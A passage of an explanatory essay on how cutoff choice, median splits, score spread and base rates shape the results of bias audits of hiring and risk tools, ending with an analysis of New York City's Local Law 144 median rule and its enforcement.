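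In the other example, being in the tallest tenth of one's sex raised lung function four times as much among male medical students as among female ones (*p* = 0.03). The interaction between height and sex was not significant when height was left continuous. Only about 38 of the 377 students were in the tallest tenth, so the fourfold difference could easily be chance.

*Dear Political Scientists* (Simonsohn, 2025) describes an invented case that closely resembles an audit. Professors rate applicants to a doctoral program, and the department chair has told them to take research experience into account when they use scores on the GRE, a standardized admissions test. They ignore the instruction and submit the logarithm of each applicant's GRE score as the rating. To check, the chair divides applicants into three bins by research experience and estimates how much a GRE point adds to the rating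 in each bin. With ratings multiplied by 100, a point adds 0.25 in the bin with the least experience and 0.18 in the bin with the most. The chair wrongly concludes that the professors followed the instruction.

The difference comes entirely from GRE scores, which average 413 in the low bin and 676 in the high one. On a logarithmic curve, each extra point adds less at higher scores. If experienced applicants had lower GRE scores instead, the same analysis would show the opposite interaction.

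The chair would also have found a false interaction by running an ordinary regression on the full, unbinned data, because that regression fits a straight line to a curve. Simonsohn shows that a model that allows a curved relationship with GRE scores correctly finds no interaction.

Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu, the political scientists who proposed this use of bins, answered an earlier version of the criticism in *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (2025). They argue that Simonsohn never clearly defined the causal quantity at issue, and that the criticism fails once that quantity is properly defined. Simonsohn replies that their definition lets GRE scores change along with experience. Both quantities are legitimate, but the chair wants to know whether the professors treated applicants *with the same GRE score* differently according to their experience. Most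 fairness audits address a similar question, so Simonsohn's definition suits them better.

### Searching for the most significant cutoff

An auditor who tries many cutoffs can find a disparity even without a third variable. Suppose a tool's scores have the same distribution in two groups. The auditor compares the groups' selection rates at every cutoff between the 10th and 90th percentiles and reports the cutoff with the smallest *p*-value. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but in a large sample the chance that at least one test gives a false alarm is about 49%.

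| Cutoffs searched | Chance of a false "significant" gap |
|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 5% |
| 25th to 75th percentile | 32% |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 49% |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 58% |

These rates come from treating the test statistic as a random process that changes gradually as the cutoff moves. They stay well below 100% despite the hundreds of tests because neighboring cutoffs classify almost everyone the same way, so their tests usually give similar results. The rates are lower in small samples because there are fewer distinct cutoffs to try.

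An auditor who searches for a cutoff between the 10th and 90th percentiles should require a *p*-value below about 0.002 to keep the overall error rate at 5%. Alternatively, the auditor can choose the cutoff on half of the data and test it on the other half. Splitting the data also gives an unbiased estimate of the gap. Without the split, the estimate tends to be too large because the auditor chose the cutoff for its extreme gap. Royston and colleagues warn that an "optimal" cutoff derived from the data leads to "serious bias".

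An auditor can search for a cutoff without intending to mislead anyone, for example by trying 0.5, then the median, then the top quarter, and reporting whichever result seems most interesting. A company can also search for a cutoff at which its tool passes.

### The dispute over median splits

Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) defended median splits in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*, which the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* published along with two replies and a rejoinder. They objected that researchers had condemned median splits largely because of one contrived data set, 16 cases that Maxwell and Delaney had invented, in which one predictor had a correlation of 0.996 with the outcome. The objection is fair about that data set, but Vargha and colleagues' formulas show that dichotomization also creates false effects at much more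 ordinary correlations.

Iacobucci and colleagues ran their own simulations, splitting one of two predictors and drawing 10,000 samples for each of 375 combinations of sample size and correlations. The split had no effect on the other predictor's coefficient when the predictors were uncorrelated, but it raised that coefficient from 0.230 to 0.256 when their correlation was 0.3, and from 0.199 to 0.242 when it was 0.5. They called these increases very small and argued that an effect of 0.043, the larger of the two, would rarely reach significance in a study of typical size.

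That argument relies on averages, and the simulations include many combinations in which the split variable has little or no relationship with the outcome, so splitting it causes little confounding. In the skills test example, splitting only the test results raises the standardized coefficient for careers from 0 to 0.15, more than three times the increase that Iacobucci and colleagues treated as the largest.

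Their other simulation paired a median split with a randomly assigned treatment. The split created no false treatment effect and no false interaction. This result is sound and doesn't depend on the details of the simulation, because random assignment makes the treatment unrelated to everything else about the participants, including the information the split discards.

McClelland, Lynch and colleagues (2015) replied that technical errors in the simulations "dramatically change the conclusions". They also argued that "there are no real benefits to median splits, and there are real costs", a line Gelman quotes in *Beyond the median split*. *A researcher's guide to regression, discretization, and median splits of continuous variables* (Rucker, McShane and Preacher, 2015) recommended regression on the full variable even where Iacobucci and colleagues' assumptions hold, because it avoids the drawbacks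 of splitting. Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) maintained in their rejoinder, *The median split*, that splits are "totally acceptable" when predictors are uncorrelated.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Iacobucci and colleagues themselves recommend keeping variables continuous whenever predictors are correlated, so the dispute is about experiments. There the critics have the better argument, because splitting a variable reduces statistical power even when it creates no false effects. Iacobucci and colleagues dismiss this loss partly on the grounds that journals don't publish null results, so those results can't mislead anyone. But auditors do publish null results, and companies cite them as evidence that their tools are fair.

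Predictors are almost always correlated in an audit of real applicants. The auditor adjusts for qualification because it may differ between groups, and if it doesn't, there is little need to adjust. Both sides would advise the auditor to keep the full measure of qualification.

The defense of median splits does apply to an auditor who gives a tool identical résumés under randomly assigned names. Splitting the résumés into strong and weak can't create a false effect of the name. But splitting the tool's own scores can create a false interaction between name and résumé strength. Suppose a certain kind of name lowers every résumé's score by exactly three points. It then changes the outcome only for résumés that would otherwise pass by less than three points, and an auditor who sees only passes and fails might conclude that the tool penalizes these names only on borderline résumés.

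## Why the gap between groups depends on where the cutoff falls

Even when two groups' scores really differ, the size of the gap that an audit reports depends on the cutoff. Among the twenty applicants, the impact ratio jumped as the cutoff moved because each person made up a tenth of a group. In a large population the ratio changes smoothly, and we can calculate how it changes if the scores are normally distributed.

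A disparity curve plots the gap between two groups at every possible cutoff, so an auditor who uses one cutoff sees only a single point on it. If *S*<sub>A</sub>(*c*) and *S*<sub>B</sub>(*c*) are the shares of groups A and B who score above *c*, the curve can show either the ratio *S*<sub>B</sub>/*S*<sub>A</sub> or the difference *S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>.

### Two groups with the same spread

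Suppose that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that A's average is higher than B's by a small amount *d*. If we measure the cutoff *c* from the midpoint between the two averages, then approximately

difference = *d* φ(*c*)

ratio = exp(−*d* φ(*c*) / (1 − Φ(*c*))).

As before, φ(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff, and 1 − Φ(*c*) is the share of people above it. Sliding a bell curve down by *d* pushes a thin slice of people, with width *d* and height φ(*c*), below the cutoff. The area of the slice is the difference in selection rates, while the ratio of those rates depends on how large the slice is compared with everyone still above the cutoff. As the cutoff rises past the median, the slice gets smaller, but the number of people above the cutoff shrinks faster, so φ(*c*)/(1 − Φ(*c*)) rises from 0.80 at the median to 1.75 at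 the top 10% and 2.67 at the top 1%.

The table gives the results for a gap of 0.2 standard deviations.

| Share of all applicants selected | Selection rates, A and B | Impact ratio for B | Difference in points | B's rejection rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.7% and 88.3% | 0.96 | 3.5 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 0.85 | 8.0 | 1.17 |
| 25% | 28.2% and 21.8% | 0.78 | 6.3 | 1.09 |
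| 10% | 11.7% and 8.3% | 0.70 | 3.5 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 1.3% and 0.7% | 0.59 | 0.5 | 1.01 |

The same tool passes the four-fifths rule if the employer selects more than about 32% of applicants and fails if the employer selects fewer. It would pass an audit that sets the cutoff at the median score, even if the employer interviews only one applicant in ten, a rate at which it fails.

The gap in scores that the four-fifths rule tolerates shrinks as the cutoff rises. With the cutoff at the median, a tool passes as long as the groups' average scores differ by less than 0.28 standard deviations. The limit is 0.13 when the cutoff selects the top 10%, and 0.08 when it selects the top 1%. A pass line of 0.8 is therefore more than three times as strict for an employer who takes the top 1% of applicants as for one who takes half. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring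 Fairness* criticizes the rule as a crude test that often singles out the wrong practices for scrutiny and misses others.

### Ratio against difference

When the cutoff moves from the median to the top 1%, the ratio between the two groups' selection rates becomes more unequal, while the difference between the rates nearly disappears. At the median, group B has 80 fewer people selected per 1,000 than group A. At the top 1%, it has only 5 fewer, but that means 8 people selected per 1,000 compared with 13 in group A.

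*Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) gives the example of a test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. If the examiners lower the cutoff until only 5% of the advantaged group fail, about 13% of the disadvantaged group still fail. The disadvantaged group was 1.85 times as likely to fail before the change and is 2.60 times as likely after it. But the advantaged group goes from being 1.27 times as likely to pass to 1.09 times, and the difference between the groups' pass rates falls from 17 percentage points to 8. The easier test therefore seems fairer if we compare pass rates, but less fair if we compare the ratio of failure rates.

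Lowering an income cutoff can increase the ratio between two groups' poverty rates while shrinking the difference between them. In 2004, Black Americans were 2.08 times as likely as white Americans to have an income below 125% of the poverty line, and 2.48 times as likely to have one below 75% of it. The difference was 16.1 percentage points at the higher cutoff and 10.6 at the lower.

Scanlan also invents four employers who hire from the same pool, in which the two groups' average scores differ by half a standard deviation. The employers differ only in how selective they are, hiring 20%, 40%, 70% and 80% of the advantaged group. The most selective employer looks the most biased by the ratio of hiring rates and the least biased by the ratio of rejection rates. The employer who hires 70% looks the most biased by the difference in rates and the least biased by the odds ratio. Scanlan calls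 it absurd to say that one employer is more biased in selecting people and another in rejecting them.

Scanlan solves this by working backward from the two selection rates to the gap in scores that would produce them. For normal scores, that gap is Φ⁻¹(*S*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*S*<sub>B</sub>). It is 0.2 in every row of the table above, and 0.54 or 0.55 at every income line in the poverty figures.

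This measure depends on the shape of the distributions. In *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX*, Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017) proved that Scanlan's pattern holds whenever the disadvantaged group becomes steadily rarer, relative to the advantaged group, as scores rise. Normal distributions with equal spread meet this condition, but if their spreads differ, the pattern fails somewhere on the scale. They therefore reject Scanlan's claim that the pattern is "essentially universal". They particularly object to his using it to explain racial differences in arrest warrants in Ferguson, Missouri, where there seemed to be no data on how the underlying factors were distributed.

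On the SAT reading test, a US college admissions exam, Black students averaged 429 and white students 531, with standard deviations of 103 and 100. Under a normal model, which is thought to fit many test scores, the ratio of Black to white students' success rates falls from 0.68 at a cutoff of 400 to 0.28 at 550 and 0.20 at 600. Scores among the applicants to any one college may be distributed quite differently, because students tend to apply where they expect to get in.

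Scanlan's measure is useful for comparing tools that employers use at different cutoffs, since it doesn't make a tool look worse just because its user is selective. It is less useful for judging how much harm a policy does, because applicants are affected by whether they are selected. A policy under which a group loses 80 places per 1,000 people does more harm than one under which it loses 5, even if both losses come from the same gap in scores. If an auditor publishes the cutoff and both groups' selection rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

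### Equal averages, unequal spread

When the groups' scores have different spreads, the cutoff can determine both the size of the disparity and which group it disadvantages. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) considers two groups whose scores both average 50 but have different standard deviations. If these are 6 and 14, the rates are as follows.

| Cutoff | Narrow group above | Wide group above | Impact ratio | Disadvantaged group |
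|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.96% | 92.3% | 0.92 | Wide |
| 43 | 87.8% | 69.1% | 0.79 | Wide |
| 50 (median) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 | Neither |
| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.20 | Narrow |
| 70 | 0.04% | 7.7% | 0.006 | Narrow |

The group with the wider spread of scores has more people at both extremes, so its members make up most of the applicants a low cutoff rejects and most of those a high cutoff selects. At a cutoff of 70, they are almost 180 times as likely to be selected as members of the other group.

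An audit at the median or a comparison of averages would show perfect equality, but the tool fails the four-fifths rule at a cutoff of just 52.5. A larger sample wouldn't help, because there is no gap at the median to detect. Filippi and colleagues give another example in which the lower halves of two groups' scores are identical, while the upper halves cluster around 70 in one group and 80 in the other. An audit at the median would again find almost no gap. The researchers also found tools in real hiring data whose audit results differed between two cutoffs.

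If the averages differ as well, the two groups' selection rates are equal at the cutoff

*c* = (*μ*<sub>A</sub>*σ*<sub>B</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>*σ*<sub>A</sub>) / (*σ*<sub>B</sub> − *σ*<sub>A</sub>),

where *μ* is a group's average and *σ* its standard deviation. Let group A have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and group B an average of 48 and a standard deviation of 14. The rates are then equal at 55. At a cutoff of 50, the tool selects 50% of A and 44% of B, and B appears to be at a disadvantage. At 70 it selects 2.3% of A and 5.8% of B, so A is selected less than half as often despite its higher average.

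### Gaps in error rates

Raising the cutoff lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate in every group, but the gaps between groups don't necessarily rise or fall steadily. Suppose a tool scores files for signs of fraud and wrongly adds three points to files from group B. Legitimate files average 40 in group A and 43 in group B, while fraudulent files average 60 in group A and 63 in group B. All four sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.

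| Cutoff | False positive rate, A and B | Gap in points | False negative rate, A and B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% and 62% | 12 | 2% and 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 16% and 24% | 8 | 16% and 10% | 6 |
| 60 | 2% and 4% | 2 | 50% and 38% | 12 |

An auditor who set the cutoff at 40 would report that the tool wrongly flags honest people in group B, while one who set it at 60 would report that it misses too much fraud in group A. Both findings come from the same three points. The false positive gap is largest when the cutoff is near the center of the honest files' scores, and the false negative gap is largest when it is near the center of the fraudulent files' scores. Moving the cutoff from the first center to the second therefore shrinks the false positive gap and widens the false negative gap. The gaps don't always move in opposite directions. In Alsayed's face recognition test, the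 false positive gap shrank as the cutoff rose, while the false negative gap stayed small and fairly steady.

### Infra-marginality

In the fraud example, the tool treats the groups differently. But error rates can differ between groups even if a score means the same thing in both and everyone faces the same cutoff. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, and it is central to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Whether people face the same standard depends on what happens to those close to the cutoff (the margin). An error rate also counts everyone far from the cutoff, and how many there are depends on how risk is distributed in each group.

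*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example involving police searches. In the example, every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and every Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race, so they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. Under a common test of discrimination, the lower success rate would suggest that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, even though they apply the same cutoff to everyone.

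The test can even get the direction wrong. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations with the same search and success rates. In both, police search 71% of "red" drivers and find contraband on 39% of those they search, and they search 64% of "blue" drivers and find contraband on 44%. In the first situation, police search red drivers whose chance of carrying contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers whose chance is at least 35%, so they discriminate against red drivers. In the second, the threshold is still 30% for red drivers but 25% for blue drivers, so they discriminate against blue drivers.

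Simoiu and colleagues developed a test that estimates the cutoffs and the risk distributions together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest police departments and found that comparing success rates could mislead in practice as well as in theory. To separate the cutoffs from the distributions, the test must assume that risk follows a particular family of curves, and that a driver's race and the police department each affect those curves separately.

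In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race, using a survey of about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%). If doctors screened everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5%, they would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they would screen 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans, which are the false positive rates.

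Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. But they would then skip some Asian Americans at fairly high risk and screen some white Americans who don't need it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy that is best for each individual gives the groups unequal selection rates and unequal false positive rates. The theorem doesn't show how large the gap will be, so it can't justify a large one by itself.

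### A worked example

Suppose a better fraud tool estimates the probability that each file is fraudulent, and its estimates are exactly right in both groups. Each group has 1,000 files.

| Estimated probability of fraud | Files in A (fraudulent) | Files in B (fraudulent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 (60) | 300 (30) |
| 40% | 300 (120) | 300 (120) |
| 70% | 100 (70) | 400 (280) |

Group A has 750 honest files and group B has 570. At a cutoff of 50%, the tool flags only the files in the bottom row, including 30 honest ones from A and 120 from B. The false positive rates are 30/750 = 4% for A and 120/570 = 21% for B.

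| Cutoff | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28% and 53% | 24% and 7% |
| 50% | 4% and 21% | 72% and 35% |

At a cutoff of 50%, honest people in B are about five times as likely to be flagged as honest people in A. Lowering the cutoff to 25% reduces that ratio to about two but widens the difference between their flag rates from 17 to 25 percentage points. An auditor could make the disparity look better or worse by choosing the cutoff, the measure or both, even though this tool treats any two files with the same risk alike.

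The gap follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group's files that are fraudulent and *v* the share of its flagged files that are fraudulent. Then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate).

At the 50% cutoff, 70% of flagged people in each group committed fraud, but the overall fraud rate is 25% in A and 43% in B. When flagged people in two groups are equally likely to be true positives but the groups' fraud rates differ, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the tool makes no false positives or catches no fraud. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that this conflict arises at any cutoff that meets these conditions.

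Error rates can differ even if fraud is equally common in two groups. Suppose that 25% of files in a third group are fraudulent, as in A, but the tool has no other information about them. It gives every file a score of 25%, which is correct on average. A cutoff of 50% then flags no files, for a false positive rate of zero, and a cutoff of 20% flags all of them. A low false positive rate can therefore result from a lack of information about a group. These scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies, but calibration doesn't guarantee fair treatment. An earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that deliberately scores applicants only by neighborhood, so that it can reject creditworthy people from minority groups who live in poorer areas.

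### Why unequal error rates may still matter

One reply is that false positives harm honest people, whatever the cause. At the 50% cutoff, investigators open the files of 120 honest people in group B and 30 in group A. An investigation can delay someone's benefits even if the tool's probabilities are accurate. A defender of the tool would answer that an honest person with a score of 70% gets the same treatment in either group. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes this argument, saying that critics confuse a group's false positive rate with the risk of error that each member faces.

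The answer is a persuasive defense against the charge of a double standard, but it doesn't settle whether the policy is acceptable, because a community can reasonably object to the total burden on its innocent members. Equal false positive rates would not necessarily help either. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if police started arresting more low-risk Black people for minor drug crimes and courts released them before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall because the denominator would include more people, even though the community would be worse off.

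In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) takes a middle position. Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do to people. In Hellman's view, a difference between groups in the balance of false positives and false negatives isn't unfair in itself, but it is a reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice.

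The defense assumes that the risk estimates are right, so biased data would undermine it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that biased data is a serious problem in criminal justice, where police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate the risk that Black people will commit crimes.

In the fraud example, suppose past investigators wrongly recorded many honest people in group B as fraudulent, and the 400 files with a score of 70% really have a 40% chance of fraud. The tool is still perfectly calibrated according to the records. But it flags people in group B whose risk is 40% and does not flag people in group A with the same risk. The true false positive rate for B is 240/690, or 35%, while an auditor would calculate 21% from the records.

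In this case, the biased records hide part of the disparity and make the rest look justified. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows how to calculate the way error rates would change under different assumptions about such bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting outcomes that are less prone to it, such as arrests for violent crimes instead of minor ones. For a fraud tool, an auditor could have new investigators check a random sample of files from both groups without seeing the scores or group labels.

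## The median rule in New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, describes it as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, and says it took effect in July 2023. If a tool produces scores, the city's rules require auditors to use the sample's median as the cutoff.

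### What an auditor has to calculate

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that it needs no audit. *Null Compliance* discusses how much discretion employers should have as one of its lessons for other lawmakers.

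If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor finds the median score of "the full sample of applicants" and calculates the share of each group that scores above it, which the rules call the scoring rate. The auditor then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The auditor does this for the two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the fourteen combinations of the two.

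Some tools fit both descriptions. If software scores applicants and the employer rejects everyone below 60, an auditor could say that the tool selects people or that it scores them. In the example with twenty applicants, the first reading gives an impact ratio of 0.83 and the second gives 0.67. The rules set only minimum requirements, so an auditor can report both ratios.

### Why averages gave way to the median

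According to Filippi and colleagues, the city's first draft, from September 2022, divided each group's average score by the highest group average. A second draft in December instead used the share of each group scoring above the median. The department explained only that issues raised in public comments had led to the new version.

Whatever the reason, the change was an improvement, because a ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. The two groups of ten applicants averaged 65.3 and 58.0, a ratio of 0.89. If the vendor added 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio would rise to 0.96, even though the applicants' order would be the same. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the share above the median as long as it preserves that order.

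A ratio of averages is also very lenient. If one group averages 50, the other group's average has to fall to 40 before the ratio reaches 0.8. At that point, if the groups are the same size and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, then 63% of the first group and 37% of the second score above the combined median, for an impact ratio of 0.59.

### The rules' own example

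The rules illustrate the calculation with an invented employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The counts in the third column follow from the rates the department gives.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 18 | 64% | 1.00 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 8 | 5 | 63% | 0.97 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 16 | 10 | 63% | 0.97 |
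| Black or African American | 32 | 16 | 50% | 0.78 |
| Two or more races | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 10 | 42% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 15 | 38% | 0.58 |

Four of the seven groups have impact ratios below four-fifths. These numbers don't show that the tool is biased, though a job seeker who found the table on an employer's website would probably conclude that it is. Of the 24 Asian applicants, 10 scored above the median, compared with 18 of the 28 Hispanic applicants. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six (*p* = 0.16 by Fisher's exact test).

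The gap between white and Hispanic applicants is barely significant when tested alone (*p* = 0.048). However, it is the largest of the six gaps between the top group and the others, and an auditor who corrected for six comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.008. Testing all seven groups at once gives *p* = 0.33.

With groups this small, at least one of the seven would have a ratio below 0.8 more than 90% of the time, even if the tool were perfectly fair. This is partly because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, which is often due largely to chance when it comes from a small group.

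The combined groups are smaller still. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had swapped scores with a white man above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75 without any change in their own scores.

Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This exemption doesn't cover a group of four people in a sample of 168, because they make up 2.4% of it. In a sample of 100,000, it would cover a group of 1,900, which is enough for a precise estimate. An exemption based on the number of people in a group would make more sense than one based on the group's share of the data.

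The rules don't require a significance test or a confidence interval. They allow an auditor to use test data when an employer has too few records for "a statistically significant bias audit", a phrase that their list of definitions doesn't explain. Statistical significance is a property of a finding rather than an audit, and a tool that treats everyone alike should produce no significant disparity however many records there are. Employers must publish the number of applicants and the scoring rate for each group, so a reader who knows some statistics can run the tests.

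### When many applicants share the median score

In the "culture fit" example, exactly half of the 168 applicants score above the median because nobody is tied at it, as is likely with a fine-grained score. Many tools use coarser scales, which make ties more likely, so it matters a great deal that the rule counts only scores above the median. Suppose a tool gives 100 applicants in each of two groups a rating from 1 to 5.

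| Rating | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 45 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 28 |
| 1 or 2 | 10 | 10 |

The median rating is 4, so only applicants with a 5 are above it. They make up 20% of group A and 12% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.60. Filippi and colleagues' definition also counts applicants at the median, which gives rates of 65% and 62% and a ratio of 0.95. Breaking the ties at random, so that exactly half of the applicants fall on each side, gives a ratio of about 0.92.

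Under the rules' wording, this audit's cutoff selects the top 16% of applicants instead of the top half, which makes the impact ratio more extreme and harder to estimate. If more than half of the applicants receive the highest rating, nobody is above the median, so every group's scoring rate is zero and the impact ratio is zero divided by zero.

Ties also give vendors a way to influence the result. A company that rounds a 0-to-100 score to whole stars before handing over its data can move the effective cutoff far from the middle. An auditor can prevent this by insisting on unrounded scores, or can publish the ratio both with and without the people tied at the median.

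### The median against a real hiring cutoff

Filippi and colleagues had a rare chance to compare the median with a cutoff that an employer used. A recruitment company gave them job candidates' scores from ten machine-learning models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The company used 50 as the cutoff between a yes and a no. After removing people whose sex or ethnicity was missing, the researchers had 77,460 candidates.

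The researchers compared a cutoff at the median score with a cutoff at 50 in twenty settings, one for each combination of ten models and two attributes (gender and ethnicity). In each setting, they calculated every group's impact ratio under both cutoffs and flagged any ratio below 0.8. They expected little difference because 50 is the middle of the scale, and the two cutoffs would coincide if the scores were spread evenly around it.

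In sixteen settings, the two cutoffs led to the same verdict for every group. In the other four, all concerning ethnicity, the verdicts differed for one group.

| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cutoff | Mistake made by using the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 | Missed a flag |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 | Raised a false flag |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 | Missed a flag |
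| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 | Missed a flag |

The disagreement over model 1 is trivial, because the two ratios differ by only 0.014 and fall on either side of the pass line. In the other three cases, the ratio changes by at least 0.10. For model 2, every group is closer to equality at the real cutoff, probably because that cutoff, 50, was well below the model's median score and most candidates passed. For models 3 and 5, the ratios are lower at the real cutoff, as they usually are when a cutoff is more selective.

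The disagreement over model 3 would not matter to an employer who wanted a tool with no flags, because both cutoffs flag its ratio for Black candidates, which is 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at 50. For models 1, 2 and 5, the cutoff determines whether the tool passes.

The city's first draft compared average scores, and that method would have done worse. It flags no group in these four settings, and its lowest ratio is 0.84, for Black candidates under model 3.

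The figure of four settings in twenty is rough. The ten models scored the same candidates for the same company, so the settings are not independent. The published tables also give no group sizes, and the group of people of two or more ethnicities may have been small. If it had 500 people and half scored above 50, a ratio of 0.775 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.71 to 0.85, even ignoring uncertainty about the top group. But the company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, where the median is more likely to give the same result. An employer who interviews only the top few percent would probably see more disagreement between results at the median and at its own cutoff.

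All four researchers worked at Holistic AI, a London firm that audits such tools. A 2025 academic study attributed roughly a fifth of the audit reports published under the law to the firm, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The firm could profit if the city required more elaborate audits, and the researchers propose more elaborate measures, which cover the whole range of scores. However, they also advise auditors to use the real cutoff if they know it, which requires no new measure.

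### Is the median a reasonable default?

The median is a reasonable choice for a single rule that covers thousands of employers. Employers that use the same tool may set different cutoffs, and some recruiters set none and read down the list. The rules also let an auditor pool records from several employers, which leaves no single decision cutoff to use. The median can be calculated from the scores alone, and it makes different vendors' results easier to compare.

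The median rule also stops vendors from choosing the cutoff that gives them the best impact ratio. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores whose averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations. The impact ratio is 0.73 with a cutoff at the median, but it would be 0.85 if the vendor could choose a cutoff that three-quarters of applicants pass. For normal scores, a cutoff at the median also preserves the most statistical power, which matters when groups are as small as those in the "culture fit" example.

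Many employers select far fewer than the half of applicants who score above the median. If two groups' scores are normal with equal spread and the published ratio is exactly 0.80, the ratio for an employer who takes the top 10% is about 0.61. The published ratio would have to be about 0.90 for the tool to meet the four-fifths rule at that cutoff. If the groups' scores differ in spread, the published ratio may not identify the right group as disadvantaged.

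Pooling data from several employers can also produce a disparity that exists at none of them. Suppose one employer has strong applicants, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and 80% of each group score above the pooled median. Another has weaker applicants, 20 from A and 80 from B, and 20% of each group score above it. Across both employers, 68 of the 100 people in A are above the median but only 32 of the 100 in B, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.47. Pooling can equally hide a disparity that exists at every employer. An auditor who calculated a separate median for each employer, or each job, would avoid both problems.

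The pooling example also shows that vendors can indirectly change the median, and therefore the cutoff, by influencing which employers' records go into the sample. The rules also don't make clear whether the median includes the scores of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor leaves these people out of the ratios, but "the full sample of applicants" could be read to include them.

On balance, the median is a sensible choice for an audit that has to choose one cutoff in advance, but it is a poor substitute for actual selection rates when the employer has them. An employer who has used a tool for a year knows whom it interviewed, so the rules could require it to publish its actual selection rates next to the ratio based on the median.

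### Enforcement by the city

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.33, the figure for Asian women in the rules' example, and keep using the tool. The city enforces only the requirements that employers commission the audit, publish the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* found that the published results were of limited benefit to ordinary job seekers because they were hard to find and use.

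The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Its December 2025 report called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives a more detailed account. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, another firm that sells these audits.

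The department relied mainly on complaints, but most test calls by the comptroller's staff to the city's 311 line never reached it. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits. AI Audits USA reports that the department found one compliance problem among them, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. According to Timko and Schmidt, the potential violations involved issues such as audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and whether companies had posted their results properly.

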